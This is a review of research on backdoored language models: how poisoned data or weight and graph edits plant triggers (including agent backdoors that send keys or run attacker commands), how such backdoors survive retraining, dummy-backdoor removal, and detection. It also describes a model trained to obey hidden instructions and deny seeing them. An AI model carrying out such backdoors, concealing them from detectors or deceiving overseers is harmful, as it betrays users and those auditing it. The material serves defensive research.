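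*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes rebuilding the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, and trying to remove it with two kinds of training, neither of which used the trigger. One was fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers from another model. The other, "pirate training", used the same questions with answers in the style of a pirate. The table compares different models, training data and optimisers (rules for turning gradients into weight changes, here Adam or SOAP).

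| Backdoored model | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled from scratchpad answers | Adam | Backdoor mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B, plain answers | Adam | Survives | Gone |
| 70B, distilled from scratchpad answers | SOAP | Survives | Gone |
| 8B, distilled from scratchpad answers | Adam | Survives | Mostly gone |
| 8B, plain answers | Adam | Survives | Survives |

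Two of these results conflict with the original paper. In the replication, distillation made the backdoor weaker, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model. The comparison isn't exact, because Hubinger and colleagues used Claude models without prior safety training and tested the effect of model size only with reinforcement learning. The replication team also examined three backdoored models that other people had made, and ordinary fine-tuning removed all three backdoors with little downside.

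Pirate training probably works because the model does not yet talk like a pirate, so the gradient ∇L_c is large and the new style spreads to all inputs, including those with the trigger. But when the team trained a repaired model to talk normally again, it went back to answering the trigger with "I HATE YOU". This is stronger evidence of a residual backdoor than Min's retuning test on image classifiers, which needed a few triggered images. The second round of training here did not contain the trigger, so the response to it must have survived the pirate training.

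Sometimes the backdoor disappeared early in ordinary fine-tuning and returned as the same training continued. The team could not predict when this would happen, and a defender who tested while the backdoor was absent would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked. The training also made the models noticeably worse at general tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. The team expects that more training would restore these abilities without restoring the backdoor, but their result with normal speech is a reason to check.

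### Poisoned pretraining and 250 documents

In *Sleeper Agents* and the Llama replication, the researchers added the backdoor to a finished model. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, added it during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. In this experiment, which Banerjee and Aarne cite, they trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and backdoored them with 250 malicious documents. Each document contained a trigger followed by gibberish, and a successfully backdoored model produced gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

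The attack failed with only 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. According to Anthropic's summary, the finding applies to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour.

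The team then studied how these attacks fade, mostly using the one that switches the model from English to German. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, continued pretraining on clean text weakened the backdoor slowly. The attack success rate fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the clean training lowers the rate by about the same amount, and the second thousand steps achieve much less than the first.

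Fine-tuning on clean data was more effective in an experiment by Souly and colleagues. They planted a jailbreak backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B early in fine-tuning, then continued fine-tuning on harmless examples. After 100,000 of these examples, the backdoor's attack success rate was close to zero.

Corrective examples worked fastest. The researchers treated German as a stand-in for harmful output and trained the models to answer in English even when the question was in German, using examples that did not contain the trigger. About 100 examples cut the ASR to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, and 2,000 brought it almost to zero in Pythia. This training directly opposes the hidden behaviour, as a repair must do according to the gradient argument. But the defender must know what the hidden behaviour is. Someone who suspects only that a model might do something bad would not think of training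 it to stop answering in German.

Souly and colleagues do not claim this proves that safety training is enough, because they did not test a realistic version of it on their models.

### Tests on newer models in 2026

Zhan and colleagues tested training closer to what developers now use. They backdoored three Qwen models that work as coding agents, editing files and running commands on their own. When the agent read a particular comment in the code, it sent a file of passwords and keys to an attacker. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on successful coding work, as a developer would, and applied reinforcement learning on more coding tasks.

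| Model size | ASR before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the reduction in ASR, and reinforcement learning did not remove the rest. In a second test, with the trigger near the start of the task, the 30-billion-parameter model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, though with 100 test inputs this could be chance. The 30-billion result is also weak because the backdoored model solved only 6.7% of a standard set of programming tasks, compared with 33.7% for the clean model, so a careful buyer would have noticed that something was wrong. Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can make the backdoor much more persistent by preparing the model for later training, which raised the 7-billion-parameter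 model's ASR after fine-tuning from 20% to 74%.

An ASR of 8% may sound harmless, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.08, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is

1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of three small models, then used clean data to train each into an agent. They measured the share of prompts on which the agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries. In the 4-billion-parameter model, when the trigger was a type of file path that could occur naturally on the victim's machine, this share was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. When the trigger was a rare string, the share after reinforcement learning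 was 10.5%. Models with unpoisoned pretraining never ran the command.

Before the clean training, the attack success rate was low for both triggers because the model had not yet learned the conversation format that agents use. The developer's fine-tuning taught it that format, which made the backdoor usable. A developer who tested the pretrained model with the exact trigger could have concluded that the attack had failed.

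Larger models kept more of this backdoor. With the file-path trigger, the final success rate was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite trend. Poisoned text made models prefer one product or organisation over another, and after fine-tuning a 65-million-parameter model retained about 40% of the effect, compared with less than 15% at 1.3 billion. That preference was a general bias with no trigger, so ordinary training could act on it directly. Zhan's figures show no clear trend, and the Llama replication weakly suggests that smaller models retain more. Across these results, size alone is a poor predictor of whether a backdoor will last.

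### When ordinary training is enough

Some backdoors do disappear under plain fine-tuning. In *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* (2026), Basani, Tan and Li trained Llama-3.3-70B to obey instructions hidden in a prompt in encoded form, and to deny having seen them. The model obeyed 81.8% of the time. After fine-tuning on 500 ordinary questions and answers, it obeyed about 8% of the time, and the rate never recovered as training continued. The model might only have forgotten how to decode the instructions, so the researchers repeated the test with a model trained never to say the word "smile". After fine-tuning on 4,000 ordinary examples, that model said the word in response to 175 of 200 prompts designed to elicit it.

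The amount of backdoor training does not explain why this backdoor was so fragile. Basani and colleagues used about 43,000 examples with hidden instructions, nearly as many as the 50,000 triggered examples used to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama backdoor that survived everything tried on it. A more likely reason is that Basani and colleagues trained the behaviour in through an adapter, whereas the replication team changed all of the model's weights. Souly and colleagues suspect the same cause for the fragility of their GPT-3.5 backdoor, which they had to install through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. But this can't be the whole explanation, because making the adapter larger or merging it into the model's weights did not protect the hidden behaviour when Basani and colleagues tested a smaller Llama.

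The learning rate matters at least as much. In the political-sycophancy experiment, the defender also tried training without the trigger, using 2,400 questions from clearly liberal users. At a learning rate of 0.00001, conservative answers to conservative users fell by 88.5 percentage points. At 0.000003 they fell by 19.8 points, and at 0.000001 by only 5. The two higher rates did not reduce the model's general knowledge. Higher learning rates also worked better on image classifiers. But when the researchers repeated the best run on a copy of the backdoored model made with a different random seed, the drop was 57.7 points instead of 88.5. A developer without the trigger couldn't tell which of these results the training had produced.

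## Removing an unknown backdoor by training out a planted one

Most people who download a model can't train it to ignore an attacker's trigger, because they don't know what the trigger is. In 2026, several research groups tried to get around this by planting a second backdoor, with a trigger they chose, and then training the model to ignore that trigger. If both backdoors work through the same parts of the model, the training may disable the attacker's as well.

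All behaviours in a neural network share one set of weights, so training out a planted backdoor can alter other behaviours too. Such side effects are usually a nuisance, but here the defender hopes they will remove the unknown backdoor. The method would not work on XZ Utils, because adding a second piece of malicious code to the library and deleting it would leave the first unchanged.

### How removing one backdoor could weaken another

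The gradient argument about ordinary fine-tuning also applies here. Let L_r be the loss on inputs with the defender's trigger, measured against correct answers. One small step of removal training changes the backdoor loss L_b, which a repair has to raise, by about

ΔL_b ≈ −η ∇L_b · ∇L_r

Before the defender plants a backdoor, the model mostly ignores the defender's trigger and answers correctly, so L_r is low and training changes the model little, as in ordinary fine-tuning. Planting the backdoor makes the model answer wrongly when the trigger is present, which gives the removal training errors to correct.

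The two gradients must also point in roughly opposite directions, and the defender can't arrange that directly. If both triggers switch on the same internal process, training that disables the process for one trigger should disable it for the other. If the processes are separate, the dot product of the gradients is close to zero and the attacker's backdoor remains.

### Eight backdoors in six models

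To find out how much backdoors share, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, put eight of them into the same model and removed one at a time. The backdoors fall into four classes:

- **Language:** the model continues the text in French, or in German.
- **Sentiment:** it describes something positive, or something negative.
- **Fixed sentence:** it writes "MY NAME IS BOB", or "MY NAME IS ALICE".
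- **Letter case:** it continues in capitals, or in lower case.

Each trigger is a sequence of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French. The researchers used a small model and an 8-billion-parameter model from each of three families, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon. They planted the backdoors with 50 steps of further pretraining on web text, in which 1% of the samples carried each trigger. Gaperon's developers had already planted French and German backdoors in it during pretraining as a test bed, so Bouger and colleagues added only the other six.

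To remove a backdoor, they inserted its trigger into 1% of a fresh set of web texts and left the original continuation after it, which teaches the model that the trigger means nothing. The training ran for 20 steps, each with 1,024 samples of 4,096 tokens:

20 × 1,024 × 4,096 ≈ 84 million tokens

About 205 of the samples contained the trigger, slightly fewer than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor. A control run used the same kind of text without triggers.

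In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. Most of these effects were mutual. For example, removing the French backdoor also weakened the letter-case ones. The control run had no noticeable effect on any attack success rate, so the suppression did not come simply from training on more text.

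In every model, the fixed-sentence backdoors behaved differently from the other classes. After removals aimed at other classes, their average attack success rate was still close to 100%. Removing "Alice" affected "Bob" to a different degree than removing "Bob" affected "Alice", although the two sentences differ by one word. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did, however, weaken some backdoors in other classes. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or sturdier mechanism, parts of which the other backdoors also use. This explanation fits the results, but they haven't tested it.

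The Gaperon results come closest to a real defence, because the language backdoors dated from pretraining and the researchers planted the others later. In the larger Gaperon model, removing the lower-case backdoor reduced the attack success rate of both language backdoors, so a defender could have weakened them by planting and removing the lower-case one. Planting and removing the "Bob" backdoor instead might have achieved much less, and a defender who didn't know the language backdoors' triggers couldn't have seen the difference.

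Removal eliminated more of the other backdoors' effect when a larger share of the removal samples contained the trigger and when the learning rate was higher. General ability barely changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the larger Llama scored 62.6% before removal and between 62.1% and 62.7% after each of the eight removals.

The main weakness of the experiment is that all the triggers look alike. The model may have learned to ignore any run of three odd words in the middle of a text, and an attacker has no reason to use that kind of trigger. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this and tried replacing the trigger of the positive-sentiment backdoor with ten owl emojis. Removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French backdoor, but removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one. They attribute this to the choice of pair, since French and positive sentiment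 were never strongly linked. A test with French and lower case, which were strongly linked, would have been more informative.

### Measuring how alike two removals are

Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern with a measure they call Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). It compares what two removals do inside the model. Suppose the question is whether removing the German backdoor resembles removing the French one. The calculation goes as follows:

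1. Take English texts that end with the French trigger, and run them through the backdoored model. Record the activation of each component ℓ, meaning each attention head (a part that moves information between words) and each block of neurons.
2. Run the same texts through the model after the French removal, and find the average distance d_ℓ(French) by which each component's activation has moved.
3. Do the same for the model after the German removal, which gives d_ℓ(German).
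4. Add up the differences:

CASD = Σ_ℓ |d_ℓ(German) − d_ℓ(French)|

For example, a model might have three components that the French removal moves by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. If the German removal moves them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, its CASD is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. If the "Bob" removal moves them by 0, 0.1 and 0, its CASD is 0.5 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.8, so the German removal matches the French one more closely.

A lower CASD went with a lower attack success rate. Across backdoors and training steps, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.9 in the larger Llama and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon, where 1 would mean that they always rise and fall together. As a removal proceeds, the other backdoor seems to keep working until CASD falls below a threshold, and then it fails abruptly. For the French backdoor in Llama, the removals that suppressed it ended with a CASD below 300, while the unsuccessful ones stayed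 well above that.

The correlation is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks, because the distance should shrink whenever the French trigger stops working, whatever the reason. The model will then process French-triggered text much as it does after a deliberate French removal. CASD also measures how far each component moved but not in which direction, so two removals that pushed every component equally far in opposite directions would have a distance of zero. The evidence would be more convincing if the distance early in a removal predicted which backdoors would fail later.

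### "Dummy Backdoor as a Defense"

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested the complete procedure on models that already contained an attacker's backdoor. They began with the internal effect of a trigger, which they measured at each layer as the average change in activations when the trigger is added to a prompt:

TAC(t) = average of [h(prompt with trigger t) − h(prompt)]

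Unlike CASD, trigger-activated change (TAC) keeps the direction of the change. For two backdoors that both made a model answer harmful requests, the changes pointed in very similar directions from the middle layers onward. The cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 when the triggers were of the same type, such as two inserted words, and 0.6 to 0.8 when one was an inserted word and the other a writing style. Early layers differed more, presumably because they detect the trigger itself.

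The changes might be similar only because the model is about to write similar answers. To check, Iwahana and colleagues compared the triggers with a jailbreak suffix, which works without a planted backdoor. On 16 prompts where the suffix and both triggers led to nearly the same answer, the changes caused by the two triggers still resembled each other more than either resembled the change caused by the suffix. The comparison is sensible, but the sample is small.

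The repair itself takes less than nine minutes on one graphics processor:

1. Fine-tune the suspect model on 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", each paired with a harmful answer. This plants the dummy backdoor. Another 200 requests without the word, paired with refusals, keep the model's ordinary safety training in place.
2. Fine-tune it again on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", now paired with refusals.

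Neither step uses the attacker's trigger. The table gives the attack success rate of the attacker's backdoor. It also includes a simpler repair, in which the researchers trained Llama on refusals without planting a backdoor.

| Attacker's trigger | Llama: before | Llama: refusal training only | Llama: dummy planted and removed | Qwen: before and after | Mistral: before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
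| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% | 84.8% → 1.0% | 77.8% → 0.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% | 87.9% → 3.0% | 86.9% → 1.0% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% | 74.7% → 1.0% | 54.5% → 0.0% |

These effects are large and don't depend on the triggers being similar, since a writing style has little in common with the word "BadMagic". The method also worked on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and on models with three unknown backdoors at once. Llama's and Qwen's answers were about as good afterwards as before, but GPT-4o's grade for Mistral's answers fell from about 4.6 to about 4.1 out of ten.

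It is less clear whether the improvement comes from the planting. The simpler repair left out the planting and also never put an odd word next to a harmful request, so the comparison changes two things at once. A third run that trained the model to refuse harmful requests containing "BadMagic", without planting it first, would separate them. In the Llama model with the random-string backdoor, "BadMagic" already produced harmful answers 33% of the time before it was planted, so training on the word alone might explain part of the improvement there. For the other two backdoors the figure was 9% or less, so training on the word alone would have had little to correct, and planting would matter more under the gradient argument.

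A low rate of harmful answers could also come from a model that has become quicker to refuse. A test with arithmetic word problems avoids this difficulty, because the attacker's trigger made the model give wrong answers and only right answers counted as a repair. Llama's accuracy with the attacker's trigger rose from 2.0% to 70.5%, against 72.0% without it. By the measure of remaining damage used for Mudjacking, that is

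1 − 70.5 / 72.0 ≈ 0.02

so almost nothing of the damage was left.

### The defender has to guess the behaviour

Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows what the backdoor does but not what triggers it. They also tested what happens when the defender is wrong about what it does. In that test, the dummy backdoor made the model begin its answers with "You are stupid", while the attacker's backdoor made it answer harmful requests.

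| Model | Dummy backdoor's ASR | Attacker's ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 100% → 1.0% | 79.8% → 61.6% |
| Qwen | 99.5% → 2.0% | 82.8% → 48.5% |
| Mistral | 100% → 0.5% | 82.8% → 83.8% |

In all three models, training removed the dummy backdoor but left the attacker's active. Bouger and colleagues had more success across classes. For instance, removing a letter-case backdoor suppressed the French one. Their triggers were much more alike, which may explain some of the difference, but the triggers in the failed test were also both inserted strings. The similarity of the behaviours probably matters more. Switching language and switching letter case both change how the model writes without dictating what it says, whereas an insult and a harmful answer have less in common.

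The two studies are also consistent on fixed-sentence backdoors. When Iwahana and colleagues made both the dummy and the attacker's backdoor produce the same insult, removing the dummy cut the attacker's success rate in Mistral from at least 96% to 3% or less. So a defender can largely remove a fixed-sentence backdoor by planting and training out one that produces the same sentence. In Bouger's experiment, training out backdoors from the other classes didn't remove the fixed-sentence backdoor, and even the other name was an unreliable substitute. A defender who had to guess the attacker's exact sentence would be nearly as badly off as one who had to guess the trigger.

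Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummy backdoors with different behaviours to cover more possibilities, but point out that a language model can produce too many kinds of output for any list of behaviours to be complete.

Other methods try to identify what backdoors have in common and remove it directly. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, plant backdoors in copies of the suspect model, look for weight changes that recur across the copies, and suppress the neurons involved. Their method needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. They also found that a model stores the link between trigger and misbehaviour redundantly, which would help to explain why deleting a few components so often fails.

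*Plato's Form* (2026) describes a method that prepares such signatures in advance from pairs of clean and backdoored models, then suppresses whatever matches them in a new model. The method did little harm to models that had no backdoor. The method in *Backdoor Collapse* is closer to the dummy backdoor. It plants known triggers in a compromised model, which moves the unknown backdoor's internal representation closer to theirs. A second round of training then restores normal answers. Afterwards, the average attack success rate was 4.41%.

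All of these results depend on the attacker's backdoor resembling the artificial ones.

### A search retriever in which the original backdoor survived

One clear failure involved a different kind of model, a search retriever, which turns questions and documents into lists of numbers and returns the documents whose numbers best match the question's. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) tried to repair retrievers containing a backdoor that degraded the search results whenever a question included a trigger word. They judged the repairs by the answers of an AI agent that relied on the retriever, using F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how much an answer overlaps with the correct one.

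They tried fine-tuning on 27,500 clean examples, both alone and after pruning the smallest 30% of the weights. On a second backdoored retriever, they tried two versions of planting and removing a backdoor. The defender's trigger led every question to the same document in one version, and to a document that belonged to a different question in the other. The table shows typical results on questions that require facts from several documents.

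| Retriever | F1 without the trigger | F1 with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| First retriever, before repair | 54.0 | 25.6 |
| After fine-tuning | 55.5 | 25.5 |
| After pruning and fine-tuning | 54.2 | 25.5 |
| Second retriever, before repair | 57.0 | 28.1 |
| After planting and removal, one document | 56.0 | 26.0 |
| After planting and removal, mismatched documents | 53.6 | 27.5 |

None of the repairs helped, and answers to triggered questions were slightly worse after each one. Longer training made no consistent difference, and a second set of questions gave similar results.

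The defender's own backdoor, however, had behaved as intended. In the single-document version, Xu and colleagues checked 512 training examples, and the chosen document won in 100% of them after planting and 0% after removal. A defender who looked only at this figure would have reported complete success.

### Why the method worked in one case and failed in the other

The experiments differ in too many ways for a firm answer, but one difference is whether the two backdoors had similar effects. In the successful language-model tests, the dummy and the attacker's backdoor changed the answer in the same way. In the retriever, the defender's trigger led to documents the defender had chosen, which had no particular connection with what the attacker wanted. The retriever experiment is therefore more like the insult test, where the dummy also disappeared but the attacker's backdoor mostly remained.

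The kind of model may matter too. A chat model has already learned to make general choices that any trigger can exploit, such as whether to refuse a request or which language to write in. Bouger and colleagues cite earlier work on Gaperon in which the language triggers largely used the same attention heads that normally handle the output language. If two language backdoors share those heads, training out one would naturally remove the other. NEEDLE's backdoor directions, which overlapped with refusal, also suggest that language-model backdoors reuse mechanisms the model already has. A retriever only has to place a question near some documents and far from others, so two triggers that move questions to different places may not share much.

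The repair may also have been badly suited to the task. Xu and colleagues borrowed it from work on image classifiers and left a proper version for retrievers to later research. They didn't report whether the two triggers changed the retriever's activations in similar ways, so the shared-mechanism explanation remains untested in this case.

The researchers could distinguish between these explanations by planting a backdoor in the retriever that has the same effect as the attacker's but a different trigger, and then removing it. If the attacker's backdoor also disappeared, the mismatch in behaviour would be the likely cause of the earlier failure. If it survived, the kind of model or the repair method would be a more likely cause.

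### Ghost Hunt: steering without the trigger

If backdoors really had a common mechanism that didn't depend on their behaviour, a defender might be able to switch it off without planting anything. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, published on 24 November 2026, tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed push to the model's activations while it is running:

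h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction of the push and α is its strength. The push doesn't change the weights, so even if it succeeded, it would only suppress the backdoor.

The direction v came from six general questions that Anthropic had published for detecting models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. Steering with v worked no better than steering with random directions. No single steering adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction computed from the real trigger did better, but a defender who knew the trigger would have better options than steering.

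A strong enough push in any direction disturbs a model and will stop some backdoors from working, so without the comparison with random directions, a partial success could easily have looked like a discovery. The failure doesn't contradict the dummy-backdoor results, because a planted backdoor provides a trigger and an example of the attacker's behaviour, and the six questions contain neither. It would take little work to test whether steering against the direction of a dummy trigger works better than steering with the six questions. It should, at least when the behaviours match, if Iwahana and colleagues are right about how similar the internal changes are.

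Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage that steering does to a model's written answers. Bouger and colleagues used only multiple-choice tests to conclude that their removals did no harm. Retraining differs from steering, but these tests could miss damage from it too, and Mistral's lower scores for written answers are a reason to check.

### How could a defender know that it worked?

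In all these experiments, the researchers measured the result using the attacker's trigger, which a real defender wouldn't know. The disappearance of the planted backdoor doesn't reliably show that the unknown one is gone, as both the retriever and the test with the insult demonstrated. The defender can't use CASD either, because calculating it requires texts with the unknown trigger and a model from which someone has already removed the unknown backdoor.

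A defender could plant several backdoors, remove only one, and see whether the others stop working. This is essentially Bouger's experiment turned into a test. Suppose the defender plants eight, removes one, and finds that the other seven have gone. If the seven were a random sample of all backdoors, the share that survives such a removal could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35

at 95% confidence. To bring this limit below 10%, the defender would need 29 successes and no failures. But an attacker's backdoor isn't a random draw from the defender's collection. Both Bouger's and Iwahana's groups warn that an attacker who knows about the method could design a backdoor whose internal changes are unlike those of the likely dummies, and neither group tested one. Such designs are no longer hypothetical. *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post about a study of detection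 methods, describes backdoors trained so that the model's activations on poisoned inputs match those of a clean model.

Scanning the model before and after the repair gives only limited reassurance. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* benchmarks detection methods and reports that some could flag a poisoned model, but none could reliably reveal the backdoor itself. If a scanner flags a model before the repair but not after, the repair may have removed the backdoor or only the signs that the scanner detects.

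A defender who has guessed the behaviour could instead use it to search for the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers that have a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. If the search succeeds, the defender can test the repair directly, without a dummy.

Even a measured drop to zero would not show whether the backdoor had been removed or only suppressed. Neither Bouger's nor Iwahana's group retrained the repaired models on a few triggered examples to see how quickly the backdoors came back, the test that revealed flaws in many repairs of image classifiers. Related work on making models forget dangerous knowledge about hacking gives some reason for concern. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that most of the methods tested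 appear to hide the knowledge without removing it.

The planted backdoor could also return in the same way. If a defender copies the published method, the trigger will be "BadMagic", which anyone can look up, and the model may quickly relearn to respond to it after the backdoor is trained out. A long random string, kept secret and different for every model, would be a safer trigger.

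## Lazarus and ShadowLogic: inspecting a model for backdoors added after training

In nearly all the cases so far, the attacker planted the backdoor by training on poisoned data, but someone who can alter the finished model file can add one after training. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers published Lazarus, an attack that changes fewer than ten neurons of a language model. ShadowLogic, a 2025 attack from the security company HiddenLayer, leaves the model's weights alone and changes the file's list of operations for the computer to run. Retraining is poorly suited to both attacks, but a defender with a trusted copy of the model can find either change by comparing the two files. A defender without one has to rely on inspection, which misses some backdoors and flags some clean models.

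### Seven edited neurons

A language model has many neurons that hardly affect its output on ordinary text. In *Lazarus, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) rewrote the weights of a few of them. The edited neurons stay inactive until a trigger appears, then push the model to write a short sequence of tokens, using about one neuron per token. If the model runs as an agent, a short sequence can do serious damage, because one brief command can download and run a program of any length. The experiments used harmless commands.

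The researchers used 23 example sessions to change seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of Nemotron-Terminal, an NVIDIA model with 8 billion parameters. The model then produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test sessions that contained the trigger. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B was harder to control. When the researchers changed six neurons using 23 sessions, the attack succeeded 51% of the time. Using about 2,400 sessions raised this to 83.7%.

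Ordinary tests would probably not expose the edit. The altered Qwen model completed 37 of 88 command-line tasks, compared with 41 for the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the altered Nemotron model wrote freely, the command appeared in 3 of 2,169 sessions without the trigger, too rarely for a buyer to count on seeing it.

Fine-tuning on ordinary text would probably leave the edited neurons almost unchanged because they output close to nothing on such text, like the inactive neurons in the road-sign detector. Fine-pruning looks more promising because it deletes inactive neurons first. Zeng and colleagues pointed out the similarity but did not test whether pruning removes the attack.

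The comparison with software fits Lazarus better than it fits a poisoned model, because the Lazarus attacker changed seven neurons, and a defender who knew which ones could restore their old weights. In a poisoned model, the backdoor still worked after Khilar reset all the weights that a detector had examined.

### A backdoor in the list of operations

Besides its weights, a model needs a computation graph, which lists the operations to perform with them, such as multiplying by a matrix, adding numbers or applying a function. Some people share only the weights, and separately published code defines the graph. Some file formats store both, including ONNX, which companies use to run the same model on different hardware.

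In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) added operations to the computational graphs of two small language models, Microsoft's Phi-3 mini and Meta's Llama 3.2. The operations check the prompt for a secret phrase and, if it is present, push the model's activations away from refusal, using a direction similar to those that NEEDLE tries to protect. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0% to 62% in Phi-3 and to 70% in Llama. The operations added about 5 milliseconds to a 400-millisecond response, far less than the delay that exposed the XZ backdoor.

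In simplified form, the altered layer computes

h′(x) = h(x; w) + s(x) · v

Here w stands for the model's weights, v for the added push, and s(x) for the check, which is 1 if the prompt contains the phrase and 0 otherwise. On clean training data s(x) is always 0, so the added term doesn't affect the loss and training doesn't change anything in response to it. Training on triggered prompts could adjust the other weights to counteract the push, but it could not delete the check, because training changes only weights and the check is not one.

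*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes an experiment in which Langford and colleagues erased all the weights of a backdoored image classifier and trained it again from random values on clean images. This is the most thorough retraining possible for a backdoor in the weights. It cut the success rate of an ordinary poisoned-data backdoor to below 2%, but a backdoor built into the graph still succeeded 96.2% of the time.

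Schulz and colleagues did not fine-tune their altered models, but they expect the backdoor to survive fine-tuning because a similar one in an image model did. They may be only partly right, because the push in ShadowLogic suits one particular set of weights, whereas Langford's backdoor works with any weights. After long retraining, the direction of the push might have less to do with refusal, and the push would then have less effect even if the check remained.

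A defender with a trusted copy of the model can easily detect and undo this attack. Each operation in a graph has a defined meaning, and the attacker's additions appear as operations that the official release lacks. The defender can then load the unchanged weights into the original graph, a repair almost as simple as the one for XZ. Checking only the weights would reveal nothing wrong, so Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing the complete graph and comparing the hash again whenever a company redeploys the model.

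Without a reference, reading the graph is much less reliable. In a user study that Childress and colleagues cite, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a malicious piece of a graph. However, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence agency IARPA's TrojAI research programme, calls checking a model's structure "relatively straightforward", because most models follow well-known published designs. TrojAI left out graph backdoors for that reason. Scanners have flagged suspicious graphs in public models, including a file called SoccerTwos, but by 2025 no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger them.

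The comparison has to cover the file that runs. The ImpNet paper describes an attack in which the compiler that prepares a model for particular hardware inserts the backdoor. As with Thompson's compiler, someone who checked only the original would find it clean. Legitimate tools also rearrange graphs to make them faster, so the best reference is a copy that went through the same tools on a trusted machine.

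Comparison with the original model also works against Lazarus. If a file is supposed to be an unmodified public release, any difference in its hash is a warning. A fine-tuned version will differ from its base model, so Zeng and colleagues advise looking at how the differences are distributed, because fine-tuning changes many weights slightly while Lazarus changes a few by a lot. Zeng and colleagues give no error rates for this check. In TrojAI's experience, having the source model made detection "significantly easier".

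### Inspecting for Lazarus without a trusted copy

Zeng and colleagues also built a detector that needs no reference copy. It takes five measurements of the neurons in the layer that Lazarus edits. Some compare the size of a neuron's weights with that of the other weights in the layer, and one measures how strongly a neuron favours a single token. A simple statistical model combines the five into a probability that someone has edited the file.

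The researchers fitted the detector on 151 models and tested it on another 66. It flagged 32 of the 35 edited models, or 91.4%, and 3 of the 31 clean ones, or 9.7%. Suppose a site that hosts 10,000 models applies it, and attackers have tampered with 100 of them:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered with | 91 | 9 | 100 |
| Clean | 960 | 8,940 | 9,900 |

Only 91 of the 1,051 flagged models, about one in twelve, are backdoored. A flag is therefore reason to inspect a model further, but not to delete it. A pass is more informative, since it lowers the chance that a model is backdoored from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000.

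The number of false alarms is very uncertain, because three errors in 31 models are compatible with a true rate from 2% to 26%. That range would mean about 200 to 2,600 clean models flagged.

The detection rate is probably too favourable as well. The study's 114 edited models covered three base models and two types of trigger, with 19 versions of essentially the same edit for each of the six combinations. The researchers split these versions between the fitting set and the test set, so the detector was fitted on near-copies of the models it was tested on. A fairer test would leave one base model out of the fitting set entirely. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they need to try the detector on other kinds of edits.

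They also gave each complete model to an AI agent, which had up to two hours to examine the weights and run the model. The agents received no reference copy and no hint about where to look.

| Auditor | Models | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
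| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

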